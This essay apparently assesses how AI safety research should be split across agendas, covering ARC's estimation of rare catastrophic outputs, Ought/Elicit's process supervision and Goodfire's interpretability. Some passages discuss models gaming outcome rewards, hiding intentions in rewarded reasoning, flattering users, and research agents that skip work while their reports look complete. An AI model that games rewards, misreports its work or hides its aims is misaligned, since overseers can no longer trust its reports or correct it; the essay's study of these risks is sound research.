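Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to how Google DeepMind's team chooses its work. In a comment on the December post, he argued that asking which project will have the most impact, or will pay off within ten years, steers people away from important scientific discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity and have uses that are nearly impossible to predict. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to work out how mechanics or evolution would change the world before inventing the theory.

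This is also an objection to portfolio reasoning, which requires funders to estimate marginal returns. If Ngo is right, those estimates will be least accurate for the most important research.

The team anticipated much of this in an appendix to the post. They say that undirected exploration may well produce the most important insights, and they agree that part of the field should work this way, though they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they expect too many people to choose it because researchers enjoy it. They also describe the two-week limit as a time to check progress, after which a researcher can continue or try another approach to the same problem. Work that takes longer, such as designing a new type of network, should have a longer limit.

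The favourite example of Google DeepMind's team, Anthropic's work on Sonnet, gives Ngo some support. That work began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. They had no proxy task, and Jack Lindsey, who led them, is wary of relying on such tasks during research. Google DeepMind's team attributes his group's success partly to unusually good judgement and partly to early access to new models, which still have plenty left to discover. If that is right, the advice to start from a task is probably better for average researchers than for the best-placed ones.

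Newton and Darwin are weaker evidence, because we don't remember most of the curious people who discovered nothing. Curiosity can also do harm. Another commenter pointed out that it drove much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about.

Rohin Shah, first author on Google DeepMind's safety plan, told Ngo he thinks that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI even if nobody understands intelligence from first principles. Another commenter agreed, adding that massive changes in scientific understanding might reduce the risk further or might just waste a lot of time. Ngo clarified that he doesn't think humanity's survival depends on somebody fully understanding intelligence, but he thinks engineering work on alignment succeeds only with some luck and can easily backfire. He considers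 the foundations of agency and mechanistic interpretability almost the only parts of AI safety that are reliably good. Shah replied that almost anything might backfire, and that he expects the engineering work as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

So the two disagree more about how much can be achieved without a new discovery than about how discoveries happen. A funder who is unsure about this has a reason to support both kinds of work, though not necessarily equally. Ngo's argument is also a poor test for individual grants, since researchers on any unproductive project can claim that its benefits are unforeseeable. It works better as a reason to set aside some money for exploration and judge the researchers on whether they are learning anything.

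### Estimating behaviour without running the model

Critics can check at least part of the Alignment Research Center's theoretical programme. Its researchers want to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Their paper *Competing with sampling* writes this quantity as E[C(M(x))], where x is an input from the situations the model will face, M(x) is the model's response, C marks whether that response is catastrophic, and E is the average over all inputs.

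The obvious way to estimate this is to run the model on many random inputs and count the catastrophes. If they are very rare, the count will probably be zero. The Center wants to calculate the estimate from the model's weights instead. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate, even if the model had never misbehaved in a test.

The Center calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, though it has no exact definition of the term. One of its examples comes from number theory. Every whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion).

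Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and their scores add up to 40. The sampling estimate of the average is 40/1,000, or 0.04, based on the assumption that the other numbers are similar. The mechanistic estimate is based on the presumption that positive and negative scores are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The unchecked scores are then expected to sum to zero, so the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. The real average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is far better.

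This is a heuristic argument, which presumes things are unrelated until somebody finds a connection. It can go badly wrong if the presumption is false. The Center's researchers believe that there is always a reason in such cases, which somebody could give the estimator as "advice". In their view, a network that does something extremely unlikely for a random network must have some structure that explains it. They have turned a version of this idea into a formal conjecture intended to measure the limits of interpretability. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a type of network on which to study it.

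According to the *ARC progress update*, the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal in 2025, which is to predict networks' outputs better than random sampling does. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that for every type of network, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling on average. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. On this definition, people understand a network when they can predict its behaviour from its parts at least as well as by running it, with the same amount of computing. This would give Gao a test for "full understanding", which he lacks.

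The latest result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function. The paper gives an algorithm that estimates the network's average output when its inputs are random numbers from a bell curve, without running the network on any input. The algorithm works out the average, spread and finer statistics of the first layer's activity, uses them to calculate those of the next layer, and continues to the last layer.

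For a network with n units in each layer and an allowed error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The Center's best algorithm takes time proportional to at most n/ε², if the allowed error shrinks fast enough as the network gets wider. For any fixed number of layers, it is therefore faster than sampling once the network is wide enough.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports experiments at realistic sizes. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. They did even better on rare events. Sampling can't estimate probabilities far below 1/N well, where N is the number of runs. With about the same computation, the Center's method sometimes estimated probabilities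 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%. For a budget of a million runs, that would be a probability of one in a hundred million.

These networks were untrained, with random weights. The algorithm assumes that their activity is close to a bell curve and tracks small departures from it. Training can make specific, more complicated departures important, and the algorithm has no way to select which ones to track. The method also gets worse as layers are added, and it often takes longer to run than sampling because the Center hasn't optimised it for the hardware. When the researchers used their estimates to train a network, the result was no better than ordinary training. The Center compares its achievement to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder.

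The result still bears on the dispute about method because it shows that reading a network's weights can work better than running it, at least in one special case. The advantage is largest for rare events, where testing is weakest. The result also supports Google DeepMind's view that researchers need an external measure of success, because the Center introduced the general method in 2022 but found the details that made it accurate only after starting to try to beat sampling.

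A public contest will test the claim further. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ways of estimating the outputs of random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks in the second phase are 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, and submissions close on 17 October 2026. That is four times as many layers as in the Center's main experiment, which should make it a hard test because the method is weak with depth. A win for entries based on sampling would be evidence against the usefulness of mechanistic methods at this size, but it wouldn't refute the principle, since somebody might still find a better algorithm. A win for mechanistic entries would be little evidence about trained networks, because the contest uses random ones.

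The larger risk to the programme is in the parts that hardly exist yet. To handle a trained network, the Center must find the structure that training adds and turn it into advice. In the personal account of the Center's work, the researcher admits that nobody there fully understands a single non-trivial problem of this type, and calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag". The Center has also spent little time on real-world inputs or on how to define the behaviour it wants. An optional part of the plan, detecting when a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, doesn't yet have a precise mathematical statement.

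A funder could make the warning sign more useful by attaching a date to it. The natural milestone is for the Center to predict a small trained network's behaviour better than sampling does, using structure that its method found during training. The Center might miss that milestone for years and still be right, as theorists sometimes are. But without a dated milestone, continued failure would be hard to tell from slow progress, and outsiders would have little reason to put more people on the programme.

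## When does building a product help alignment research?

The Alignment Research Center mostly sets its own milestones. A team with a product has less control over how its work is tested, because people stop using a tool that doesn't help them. In 2022, the non-profit Ought explained why it hoped to learn more about alignment from its research assistant, Elicit, than it had from artificial experiments. There is now some evidence on whether it did.

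### Splitting a question into steps

Ought's starting point was factored cognition. In the strict version, the parts must be self-contained, so that someone who has never seen the main problem could solve any one of them. Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, gives the example of a researcher who asks about a medical trial, "Was this a double-blind study?" In such a study, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. The question splits roughly like this:

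- Were the participants blinded?
  - Did the study use a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs mention placebos?
    - Does this particular paragraph say that there was one?
  - Could the participants tell which group they were in?
- Were the researchers blinded?

At the lowest level, a model reads one paragraph and answers one question about it. It gives a confidence level and points to the most relevant phrases, so a person can check the answer quickly. Further steps combine the small answers into larger ones.

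Splitting the task also gives developers another way to train the system. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (April 2022) contrasts process supervision with outcome supervision. Under outcome supervision, developers judge the final result and adjust the whole system to improve it. Under process supervision, they divide the task into steps that people understand and give feedback on each step. For an AI that advises a company on hiring and product launches, outcome supervision would reward decisions that turned out to make money. Process supervision would teach the AI to choose what looks good in advance to a human supervisor, who has other AI tools to help evaluate the options. Ought expected most real systems to fall between the two.

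Ought saw two advantages in supervising the steps of a system's reasoning instead of their outcomes. First, people can judge the reasoning behind a thirty-year policy forecast now, without waiting to see whether the forecast was right. Second, if developers don't reward outcomes, the system can't gain reward by gaming the measure of them. When developers train a whole system on whether its answers look good, it gets the same reward whether it means well or only pretends to. Ought hoped to use small models for the individual steps, because a small model with a narrow job is less able to hide a plan and is easier to test.

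Splitting a task into steps lets mistakes accumulate. Suppose an answer depends on ten steps, each right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the answer is right only 60% of the time. To get it right 95% of the time, each step would need to be 99.5% reliable. When developers train a system as a whole, its parts can learn to compensate for each other's errors. Ought conceded that such training can almost always do better on any single measure, and that it had already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

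Ought wanted developers to have its method as a workable alternative if early advanced systems started causing trouble, and someone had to build up the know-how before then. This is a good reason to include the method in a portfolio even if it is unlikely to become the standard one.

### Experiments that were hard to interpret

Ought first tested factored cognition on people because language models were not yet good enough. According to the lab's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, the earliest experiments were small and the participants already knew the research background.

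Ought ran a larger experiment from September to November 2018, in which 103 volunteer programmers solved mathematical puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes to read the notes and code that earlier players had left, add something useful, and hand over to a player who had never seen the problem. They started 40 puzzles and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes.

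Players in the relay did best when someone before them had left a small, well-defined job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent their whole turn reading it. The 41 players who worked on one puzzle made substantial progress, but one line of the code contained an error that nobody found in ten minutes. On another puzzle, the relay's answer was wrong by only about 0.00000001.

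These results don't show that factored cognition fails, because the puzzles may have been unsuitable, the players were inexperienced, and the software was a shared document and a code editor. Ought concluded only that a relay of beginners is probably less efficient than one person at this kind of puzzle. In 2019 it moved on to special software that showed each participant only one part of the problem.

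Ought had the same difficulty with later experiments. It could have studied essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts, but had no good way to choose among them. When an experiment failed, the method might have been wrong, or it might have worked on a simpler version of the task. Ought's staff said in 2022 that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right method.

A team learns far more from a failed experiment when it is confident that it chose a suitable task. Suppose an experiment succeeds only if the method is sound and the task is suitable, and the team gives each a 50% chance. After a failure, the team should still give the method a 33% chance of being sound. If the team had been 90% sure that the task was suitable, the same failure would reduce the method's chance to 9%.

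### The reasons for building Elicit

At the question-and-answer session, someone asked why Ought thought its approach was better than working on alignment directly. Ought answered that different teams should pursue different approaches, that there is probably no single best one, and that much depends on the problem and how well it suits the team. Ought's agenda needed people who care about good reasoning and want to apply it to hard problems, such as researchers reading scientific papers. If Ought had been working on the more theoretical problem of how to get a model to report what it knows, it probably wouldn't have built a product.

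Ought's main research reason for building a product was that users would supply the tasks. Researchers already spend much of their time judging the strength of evidence, so Ought no longer had to guess whether a question about blinding was worth splitting into smaller questions. The staff also liked building things, got feedback faster, and found it motivating to help people now.

Ought also argued that alignment research will eventually have to move from theory to practice. One way is to finish the theory first, then design algorithms, then put them to use. Another is to develop all three together, so that problems in one can lead to changes in the others. Ought saw merit in both but thought some groups should take the second approach, especially if advanced AI may arrive soon.

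James Brady, also of Ought, wrote that alignment researchers already knew many things to avoid but lacked methods that were both safer than the usual ones and competitive with them. If Elicit showed that such a method worked, he argued, others would copy it out of self-interest. Elicit later called safer systems that bring a company immediate value "alignment windfalls". In Dung and Mai's terms, this is a negative safety tax. AE Studio relies on the same reasoning, which holds only while the safer method keeps up with the alternatives.

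Ought acknowledged that combining research with a product had drawbacks. Customers may have no use for an impressive research result, and may most want a feature that teaches researchers nothing. The models of 2022 were barely good enough to replace crowd workers, which limited what the lab could learn from them. Sometimes the best way to improve a product was to use a larger model. Success, like failure, is therefore ambiguous, because users may be happier due to a better model and not because Ought split the task well. The lab also worried that it would split tasks unnecessarily because splitting was its favourite method.

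Critics of factored cognition accept that many jobs split well, as assembly lines show. They doubt that alignment research can be split completely, and a single essential part that no one can split would be enough to block it. Even if Elicit succeeded completely as a tool for literature reviews, that wouldn't show whether such a part exists in alignment research.

### What became of the bet

In its April 2022 summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Ought reported that the product had about 1,500 monthly users. By August it had about 10,000, and by September 2023 more than 200,000, according to Elicit.

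In September 2023 the research lab's board sold the intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, and most of the staff moved there. Ought (2023) expected its operations to be minimal for the next few years, though it might resume work if its shares in Elicit pay off. The new company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm with a stated social purpose. It raised $9 million at the start and another $22 million in February 2025.

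That $31 million is close to the funding for the whole Alignment Project, and it came from investors who would probably not have funded another alignment agenda. A product can therefore enlarge a field's portfolio without taking money from its other research, although it does take people from that research and its investors want a return.

In 2022 Ought said that, as a non-profit, it had no obligation to succeed commercially, and that a for-profit would find it harder to balance research against users' wishes. By April 2026 the company Elicit was making that kind of trade-off. In *What's going on in AI?* (2026), part of an update for investors, Elicit says it can't start with problems that lack good revenue potential. Its best market so far is health economics, where drug companies estimate whether a treatment is worth its price. It had agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest drug companies.

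Elicit gives good reasons for this choice. The work matters in itself, its answers are hard to check, and it requires reasoning across science, economics and regulation, as many important decisions do. It also lists drawbacks. Much of the work is persuading authorities to approve spending on a drug, whereas Ought had wanted AI to help with reasoning more than with persuasion. Apart from its possible use against AI-generated biological risks, the field isn't central to managing advanced AI. And clinical data make its questions easier than the hardest ones in AI governance and alignment.

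So Elicit stayed connected to the original research problem, but less closely. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, which discusses AI tools for better reasoning, warns that general AI progress or commercial interests can overwhelm such projects, and Elicit has had to deal with both.

### Steps or outcomes?

Ought's technical approach looked promising at first. In 2023 OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that a model that judged each step of a solution picked correct answers much more reliably than one trained only on final results. OpenAI said it didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, still recommends process supervision for tasks without clear answers, and says that in theory it largely prevents a model from gaming its reward.

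Frontier training then seems to have gone the other way. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Stuhlmüller says that today's models learn from outcomes. He guesses that companies often grade final reports, including whether they look like an expert's work, but rarely grade the steps the model took to produce them. He calls this speculation, and the claim helps his company, which sells a remedy. But he has no obvious reason to concede that his side lost the argument over training unless he believes it.

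He had recently asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he asked how many they had analysed, some replied that they had not done all 100. A customer who read only the finished report wouldn't have known. This is an anecdote from a competitor, but it matches the failure that Ought predicted, in which the system learns to produce work that looks right.

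Elicit's remedy is a small programming language. The AI agent writes a plan, such as "screen all these papers, then extract data from each", and ordinary software runs every step on every paper. Jungwon Byun, Elicit's other founder, says that paper number 9,999 gets the same treatment as number 5. Stuhlmüller also says on Cognitive Revolution that he thinks Anthropic recently launched a feature with similar properties. If he is right, the step-based approach is competitive enough for a frontier company to use, as Brady hoped, although there is no sign that Elicit caused Anthropic to adopt it.

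However, the method that spread organises models after training, while Ought's safety argument was about how developers train them. That argument relied on small parts that had no shared goal and little capacity to hide anything. Elicit still does a little training of its own, mainly to save money, but it now also relies on frontier models. If one of those models learned to deceive during its training, a program that calls it 10,000 times would run a deceptive model every time. Developers can use the program to prove that the model received every paper, but not that it answered honestly.

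Elicit also does not guarantee accurate results. Bianchi and Vogt (2025) tested how well it extracts data from randomised trials and concluded that people still need to verify its results. *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis*, a project description from the British health research unit NIHR HAPRU, notes that some government and health bodies already use Elicit, though nobody yet knows how reliable it is. The company behind Elicit reports better results, such as beating five other systems at finding biomedical papers, but it ran that comparison itself.

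Building tools taught the team at Ought something about its own idea. Around 2021 Ought made a program for inspecting every step of a long chain of model calls. Byun says they learned that reading the steps in order doesn't scale, because the checker ends up repeating the work. It is often better to change an input and see whether the conclusion changes as it should, or to look for contradictions. Stuhlmüller would like AI systems to attach a "certificate" to each answer, meaning evidence that lets someone check the reasoning without having watched it. Mathematicians have formal proofs for this, but there is not yet a good equivalent for questions such as whether any published paper refutes a claim.

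Supervising steps also carries a risk that the 2022 argument did not stress, which is that rewarding a model for written reasoning that looks good may teach it to hide its intentions. In the same Cognitive Revolution interview, the host, Nathan Labenz, says that companies intend to avoid such rewards for this reason. Stuhlmüller suggests also looking at what the model does, for example whether it opened the methods section of a paper before judging its conclusions. Actions like this are harder to fake than written reasoning, though a model rewarded for opening the section could learn to open it and ignore its contents.

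Researchers are still working on process-based supervision, and this work doesn't need Elicit's customers. According to a January 2025 update to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, the idea is now also called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). The developer rewards each action based on what an overseer thinks of it in advance and ignores its later results.

### Selling interpretability

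Goodfire, an interpretability company, sells a different part of alignment research. Its 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes tools it wants to build that would let developers audit a model, trace a fault to its cause, and edit the model to remove the fault. The essay's main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's testers had noticed before the release that something felt "off". Goodfire argues that good debugging tools might have let them follow up that suspicion and find the cause.

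AI companies would have an obvious reason to buy such a tool, because a flattering chatbot embarrasses them within days. They have a weaker commercial reason to pay for detecting a model that behaves perfectly while it waits for a chance to misbehave, since customers have nothing to complain about. The same methods might work on both problems, but sales would show only that they work on flattery. Goodfire counts sparse autoencoders among the existing tools, though in independent tests these mostly did no better than simple probes. Those tests didn't cover Goodfire's products, but they are a reason to ask the company for the same comparison.

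Goodfire also studies scientific models, where a product could be a fair test of the research. It reports recovering a species' place on the tree of life from the internal activity of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. Biologists already know much of that tree, so they can check the answer, a check that language models don't offer. But a genetics model has no overseer to deceive, so a method that interprets it well might still fail on a model that conceals information.

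Goodfire and Elicit have both found work in the life sciences, with Goodfire announcing a collaboration on genomic medicine in September 2025. Customers in this field have money and the answers are often checkable, so it is a good place to test whether a tool finds real structure or just follows a procedure. Neither company's customers have much reason to pay for tests of deception, so philanthropists or governments will probably have to fund them.

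Companies that sell safety tests to AI developers have a more direct conflict of interest, because the buyer usually wants to pass. A tester that fails too many models may lose business to a more lenient one. Requiring developers to publish the results would help, as would having someone else choose and pay the tester.

### Does the product speed up AI?

The most serious objection to Ought's approach was that a better research assistant helps everyone, including those who make AI more capable. In 2022, one questioner asked why an AI that can plan its way through vague, complicated problems wasn't exactly what people feared. Ought answered that such systems are dangerous when nobody knows how to steer them, and that its step-by-step design was meant to avoid this. Ought didn't base its case for safety on Elicit only giving advice, because advice and action differ little when a system is very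 capable.

Ought expected Elicit to reduce risk overall by improving safety research and moving machine learning towards a safer design, even if it also contributed something to capabilities. It argued that a tool useful enough to speed up capabilities much would be just as useful for safety, so the benefits would grow along with the harm.

That doesn't show the benefits are larger. If Elicit made both kinds of research 5% faster, safety work would be no further ahead relative to capabilities, and dangerous systems would arrive sooner, leaving less time to change laws and institutions, which takes years. The balance depends on who uses the tool. In 2022 Ought admitted that it was not yet supporting safety researchers well, and in 2023 Elicit named OpenAI among the companies whose researchers used it.

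Ought had a better reply: Elicit would probably add little to AI progress compared with organisations trying to advance AI directly. A rough calculation supports this. Users said the tool saved them one or two hours a week. If all 10,000 monthly users in August 2022 had saved that much every week, the total would have equalled the work of 250 to 500 full-time researchers, spread over every field of science. The true figure was surely lower, and only a small part can have gone into AI.

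A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* warns that people can easily convince themselves their own project helps alignment, because they want their work to be good and most of the ways it might help haven't happened yet. Ought promised to monitor how people used Elicit and to change its plans if the downsides outweighed the benefits, but it didn't say what evidence would lead it to do so. A funder could have asked Ought to report each year what share of Elicit's use came from safety research and what share came from AI development.

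By 2026 the objection that Elicit would speed up AI developers was much weaker, because the company was concentrating on drug companies and the large AI developers had their own research agents. The same facts also weaken the case for Elicit as a safety project, since a tool that AI developers hardly need does little to change how they train their models.

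## How do team fit and researchers' own choices shape the split?

Ought built Elicit partly because the work suited its staff. The calculations for agendas A and B left out this kind of fit. They assumed that researchers were interchangeable and that a funder could move them at will. In practice, a team's skills, tools and enthusiasm make it better at some work than other work, and many researchers choose their own projects.

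### How much fit is worth

Suppose team X can produce 10 units of results a year in interpretability or 6 in theory, while team Y can produce 4 in either. If both fields need a team, X should do interpretability and Y should do theory, even though X is better at both. X gives up 1.67 units of interpretability for each unit of theory it produces (10 ÷ 6), while Y gives up only one, so Y has the comparative advantage in theory. Swapping the teams would add two units of theory and lose six of interpretability, which makes sense only if a unit of theory is worth more than three of interpretability.

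A funder might also put both teams in one field. The table shows the total value of each arrangement, in units of interpretability, for four opinions about what a unit of theory is worth.

| Arrangement | Theory worth 0.5 | Theory worth 1.5 | Theory worth 2 | Theory worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on interpretability | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| X on interpretability, Y on theory | 12 | 16 | 18 | 26 |
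| X on theory, Y on interpretability | 7 | 13 | 16 | 28 |
| Both on theory | 5 | 15 | 20 | 40 |

With Y on theory, X should move to theory only if a unit of theory is worth more than 1.67 units of interpretability. A funder who values theory 50% more highly should therefore keep X on interpretability, because a year of X's work is worth 10 units there and 9 in theory. If returns diminish, a split would be best over a wider range of relative values, since moving X would leave nobody on interpretability.

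So fit can outweigh a moderate difference in value between agendas, but not a tenfold one. Agendas may well differ by that much, but a funder can't act on the difference without some idea of which agenda is better. The less she can tell, the more weight she should give to fit. Suppose she is sure that a unit of one agenda is worth 10 and a unit of the other is worth 1, but has no idea which is which. Each then has an expected value of 5.5 per unit, so she should decide entirely on fit.

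Teams are biased judges of their own fit, since people who enjoy a kind of work tend to think they are good at it. Teams can also learn, but the output they lose while learning can matter more than how good they eventually become. If theory is worth 2, X would gain 2 units a year by moving, because its 6 units of theory would be worth 12. But suppose X spends its first year mostly learning and produces only 2 units of theory, worth 4. It loses 6 units that year and needs three more years to make them up. If theory is worth only 1.75, it needs 13 more years.

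### What it costs to change direction

Scientists in other fields seem to have much less impact when they change direction. *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Dashun Wang of Northwestern University and colleagues, measured how far each of millions of papers and patents departed from its authors' previous work. In nearly every field, later impact fell steeply as that distance grew, and the penalty has increased over the past five decades.

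Scientists who change direction may differ from those who stay; for example, their earlier work may have been going badly. The researchers therefore also looked at unexpected events that pushed scientists out of an area or pulled them into a new one, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and again found substantial penalties. Some of the penalty may reflect reputation more than quality, since other scientists may be slow to cite a newcomer.

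In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard economist Kyle Myers asked how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of its research through open competitions but also sets some money aside for particular topics. In a summary for a general audience, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (LSE, 2019), he puts a typical targeted programme at $2–3 million and gives opioid abuse therapy and children's brain tumours as examples.

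Myers measured how far each scientist would have to shift their research to apply. According to the American Council on Science and Health, he compared the wording of the scientist's earlier abstracts with the research objectives in the call for applications, and more shared vocabulary meant a smaller shift. He then estimated how the chance of applying changed with the size of the shift and the money on offer, while accounting for scientists' expectations about who else would apply. To judge whether the grants were productive, he compared applications submitted in the same year to the same NIH institute and review panel.

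Myers found that getting scientists to change topic even slightly takes a lot of money. The abstract of an earlier draft, posted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), says that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls a change of that size qualitatively small. The abstract of the published article omits the figure but still calls the switching costs large. It adds that the extra cost may be more than offset, because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants.

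A scientist who applies for a grant may get nothing, so the expected value of applying is less than the grant. About one in thirteen applications to the Alignment Project succeeded, and the average grant was perhaps £450,000, so a typical applicant could expect about £35,000, before allowing for the time spent applying. That gives an established chemist little reason to retrain. Yet hundreds of people applied, which suggests that many of them needed little retraining. A learning theorist who proves a theorem about debate, for example, is applying familiar methods to a new question. A funder can make the switch easier by describing an alignment problem in the language of another discipline.

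### Does this apply to a young field?

Changing topics is probably easier in AI safety than in biomedicine. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, animals and staff, while many alignment researchers run experiments on the same few open models with similar code. Someone who moves from interpretability to control keeps much of what she knows. Most agendas are only a few years old, so researchers have less specialised experience to give up, and a newcomer can reach the front of a small agenda fairly quickly.

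Moving between experiments and theory is harder. An engineer who trains models may need years of mathematics before she can contribute to the Alignment Research Center's programme, and a theorist may never become a good engineer. The evidence from older sciences may be a reasonable guide for this move.

The research on switching concerns people who already have a direction. Newcomers have much less to lose. At its recent rate of growth, the technical field gains roughly 125 people a year. If a quarter of them went into theory, the number of dedicated theorists would rise from about 12 to more than 40 without anyone leaving another agenda. Funders who want a different split should therefore focus mostly on where new people start. Supervision limits this approach, since a dozen theorists can't train thirty newcomers in a year and still do much research.

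Early choices also matter more because switching to a different kind of work is hard. If most newcomers join whatever work is popular when they arrive, the field may still be concentrated there ten years later, after the reasons for that work's popularity have gone.

### Can a community settle too early?

Individual researchers usually work on what looks best to them. Kitcher's chemists crowded onto one method even though they knew each method's chance of success. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a harder case, in which researchers learn how good a method is only by using it. Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe his 2007 model, which works like this:

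1. Everyone knows that method A succeeds 50% of the time. Method B really succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that B is the better method.
3. In each round, she tries the method she currently prefers 1,000 times and counts the successes.
4. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, and uses Bayes's rule to update her belief.
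5. The rounds continue until everyone uses A or everyone is almost certain that B is better.

The danger is that everyone switches to A. Using A teaches nobody anything about B, so they would get no new evidence that could lead them to switch back. This can easily happen by bad luck, since B, the better method, succeeds fewer than 500 times in about 46% of batches of 1,000 trials. A researcher who is 52% confident in B and sees 485 successes is reasoning correctly if she lowers her confidence to 49% and switches to A.

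Zollman compared patterns of communication among researchers. When everybody sees everybody's results, an unlucky run can convince the whole community at once to abandon the better method. When researchers form a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, some usually don't see the unlucky results and keep using the better method. Their later results can persuade the others to return to it. Researchers in a ring take longer to agree but are more likely to agree on the better method.

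His 2010 model gives the same result when the researchers are ignorant about both methods. Each starts as if she had already seen some successes and failures with each method, and adds new results to that record. Suppose one researcher starts with three successes and one failure for A, and one success and three failures for B. She expects A to work 75% of the time and B 25%. If the true rates are 75% and 80%, her results with A keep matching her expectations, so she never tries B.

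Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In the early twentieth century, some doctors suspected bacteria and others blamed acid. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and persuaded most of the profession to drop the idea. His stain doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. Robin Warren saw them in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall eventually won a Nobel Prize for showing that they cause most ulcers. Palmer's colleagues had good reason to believe such a large study, but few of them kept looking for bacteria.

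Stubbornness, like poor communication, can keep a community exploring both methods. In the 2010 model, researchers with very strong initial opinions don't abandon a method after one bad run, even when the community shares everything. But when researchers are both stubborn and badly informed, they may never agree. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which means disagreement that lasts long enough for researchers to test the options and then ends.

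### How narrow the effect is

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulation with a much wider range of numbers, at least 10,000 times for each setting. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points once B succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished by 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as the community grew. With 100 researchers and B's original success rate of 50.1%, the ring always found the better method and the fully connected community found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected community.

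Poor communication helps only when researchers have trouble telling the methods apart, because the methods are almost equally good, the community is small, or each round produces little data. Otherwise it slows everyone down. Rosenstock and colleagues also tested a related model in which researchers sometimes try the method they think is worse. When researchers did this 35% of the time, full communication was better than the ring, though that difference also shrank when the methods were easier to tell apart.

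The original case is also not much of a worry because if one method succeeds 50.1% of the time and the other 50%, a community that picks the wrong one loses almost nothing. An early mistake matters much only when the methods differ a lot, and then 1,000 trials a round are usually enough to detect the difference. Early mistakes are more worrying when the difference is large and the community has very little data.

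Alignment may have that combination. Agendas have few researchers, decisive results are rare, and nobody can count how often an agenda has succeeded at making a superhuman system safe. But the model assumes that researchers who keep using a method eventually learn its success rate. If alignment researchers get no such feedback, prolonging their disagreement won't lead them to the truth and is useful only as a hedge.

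Even where early agreement is a danger, hiding results is a bad remedy because others may then repeat the work. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest encouraging some researchers to continue with the less promising option, and agreeing in advance on how much evidence it takes to abandon one. Both approaches let everyone use all the data. An AI safety funder could promise to support an agenda for three years, even if one paper is disappointing.

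The time lost in switching agendas may already provide some of this protection. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists "behavioral inertia" among the things that help groups by preserving several solutions for a while. A researcher who would lose a year by moving has a reason to stay with her agenda after one bad result, though the same inertia becomes a problem if she stays for ten years. When Google DeepMind deprioritized sparse autoencoders, other groups went on publishing about them. Some of that work was probably wasted, but it gave the method a chance to recover if the negative results had been misleading.

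### Why competitors choose similar projects

Researchers may also crowd into the same approaches when they all fully understand the options, because of how they are rewarded. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) starts from the fact that society usually benefits only from the best solution to a problem, so a second discovery of the same thing adds little. Society benefits equally whichever team succeeds, but the winner gets most of the money or credit, so each team cares a great deal about winning.

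In one model, two teams each choose a project on a line. Projects near the middle are conventional, while those near the ends are unusual and so cost more or are less likely to work. The closer together the two projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. If one team moves away from the other, the chance that one succeeds where the other fails goes up. Society gains from this, but part of the gain goes to the rival, and the team that moves doesn't count that part. Both teams therefore stay too close to the middle.

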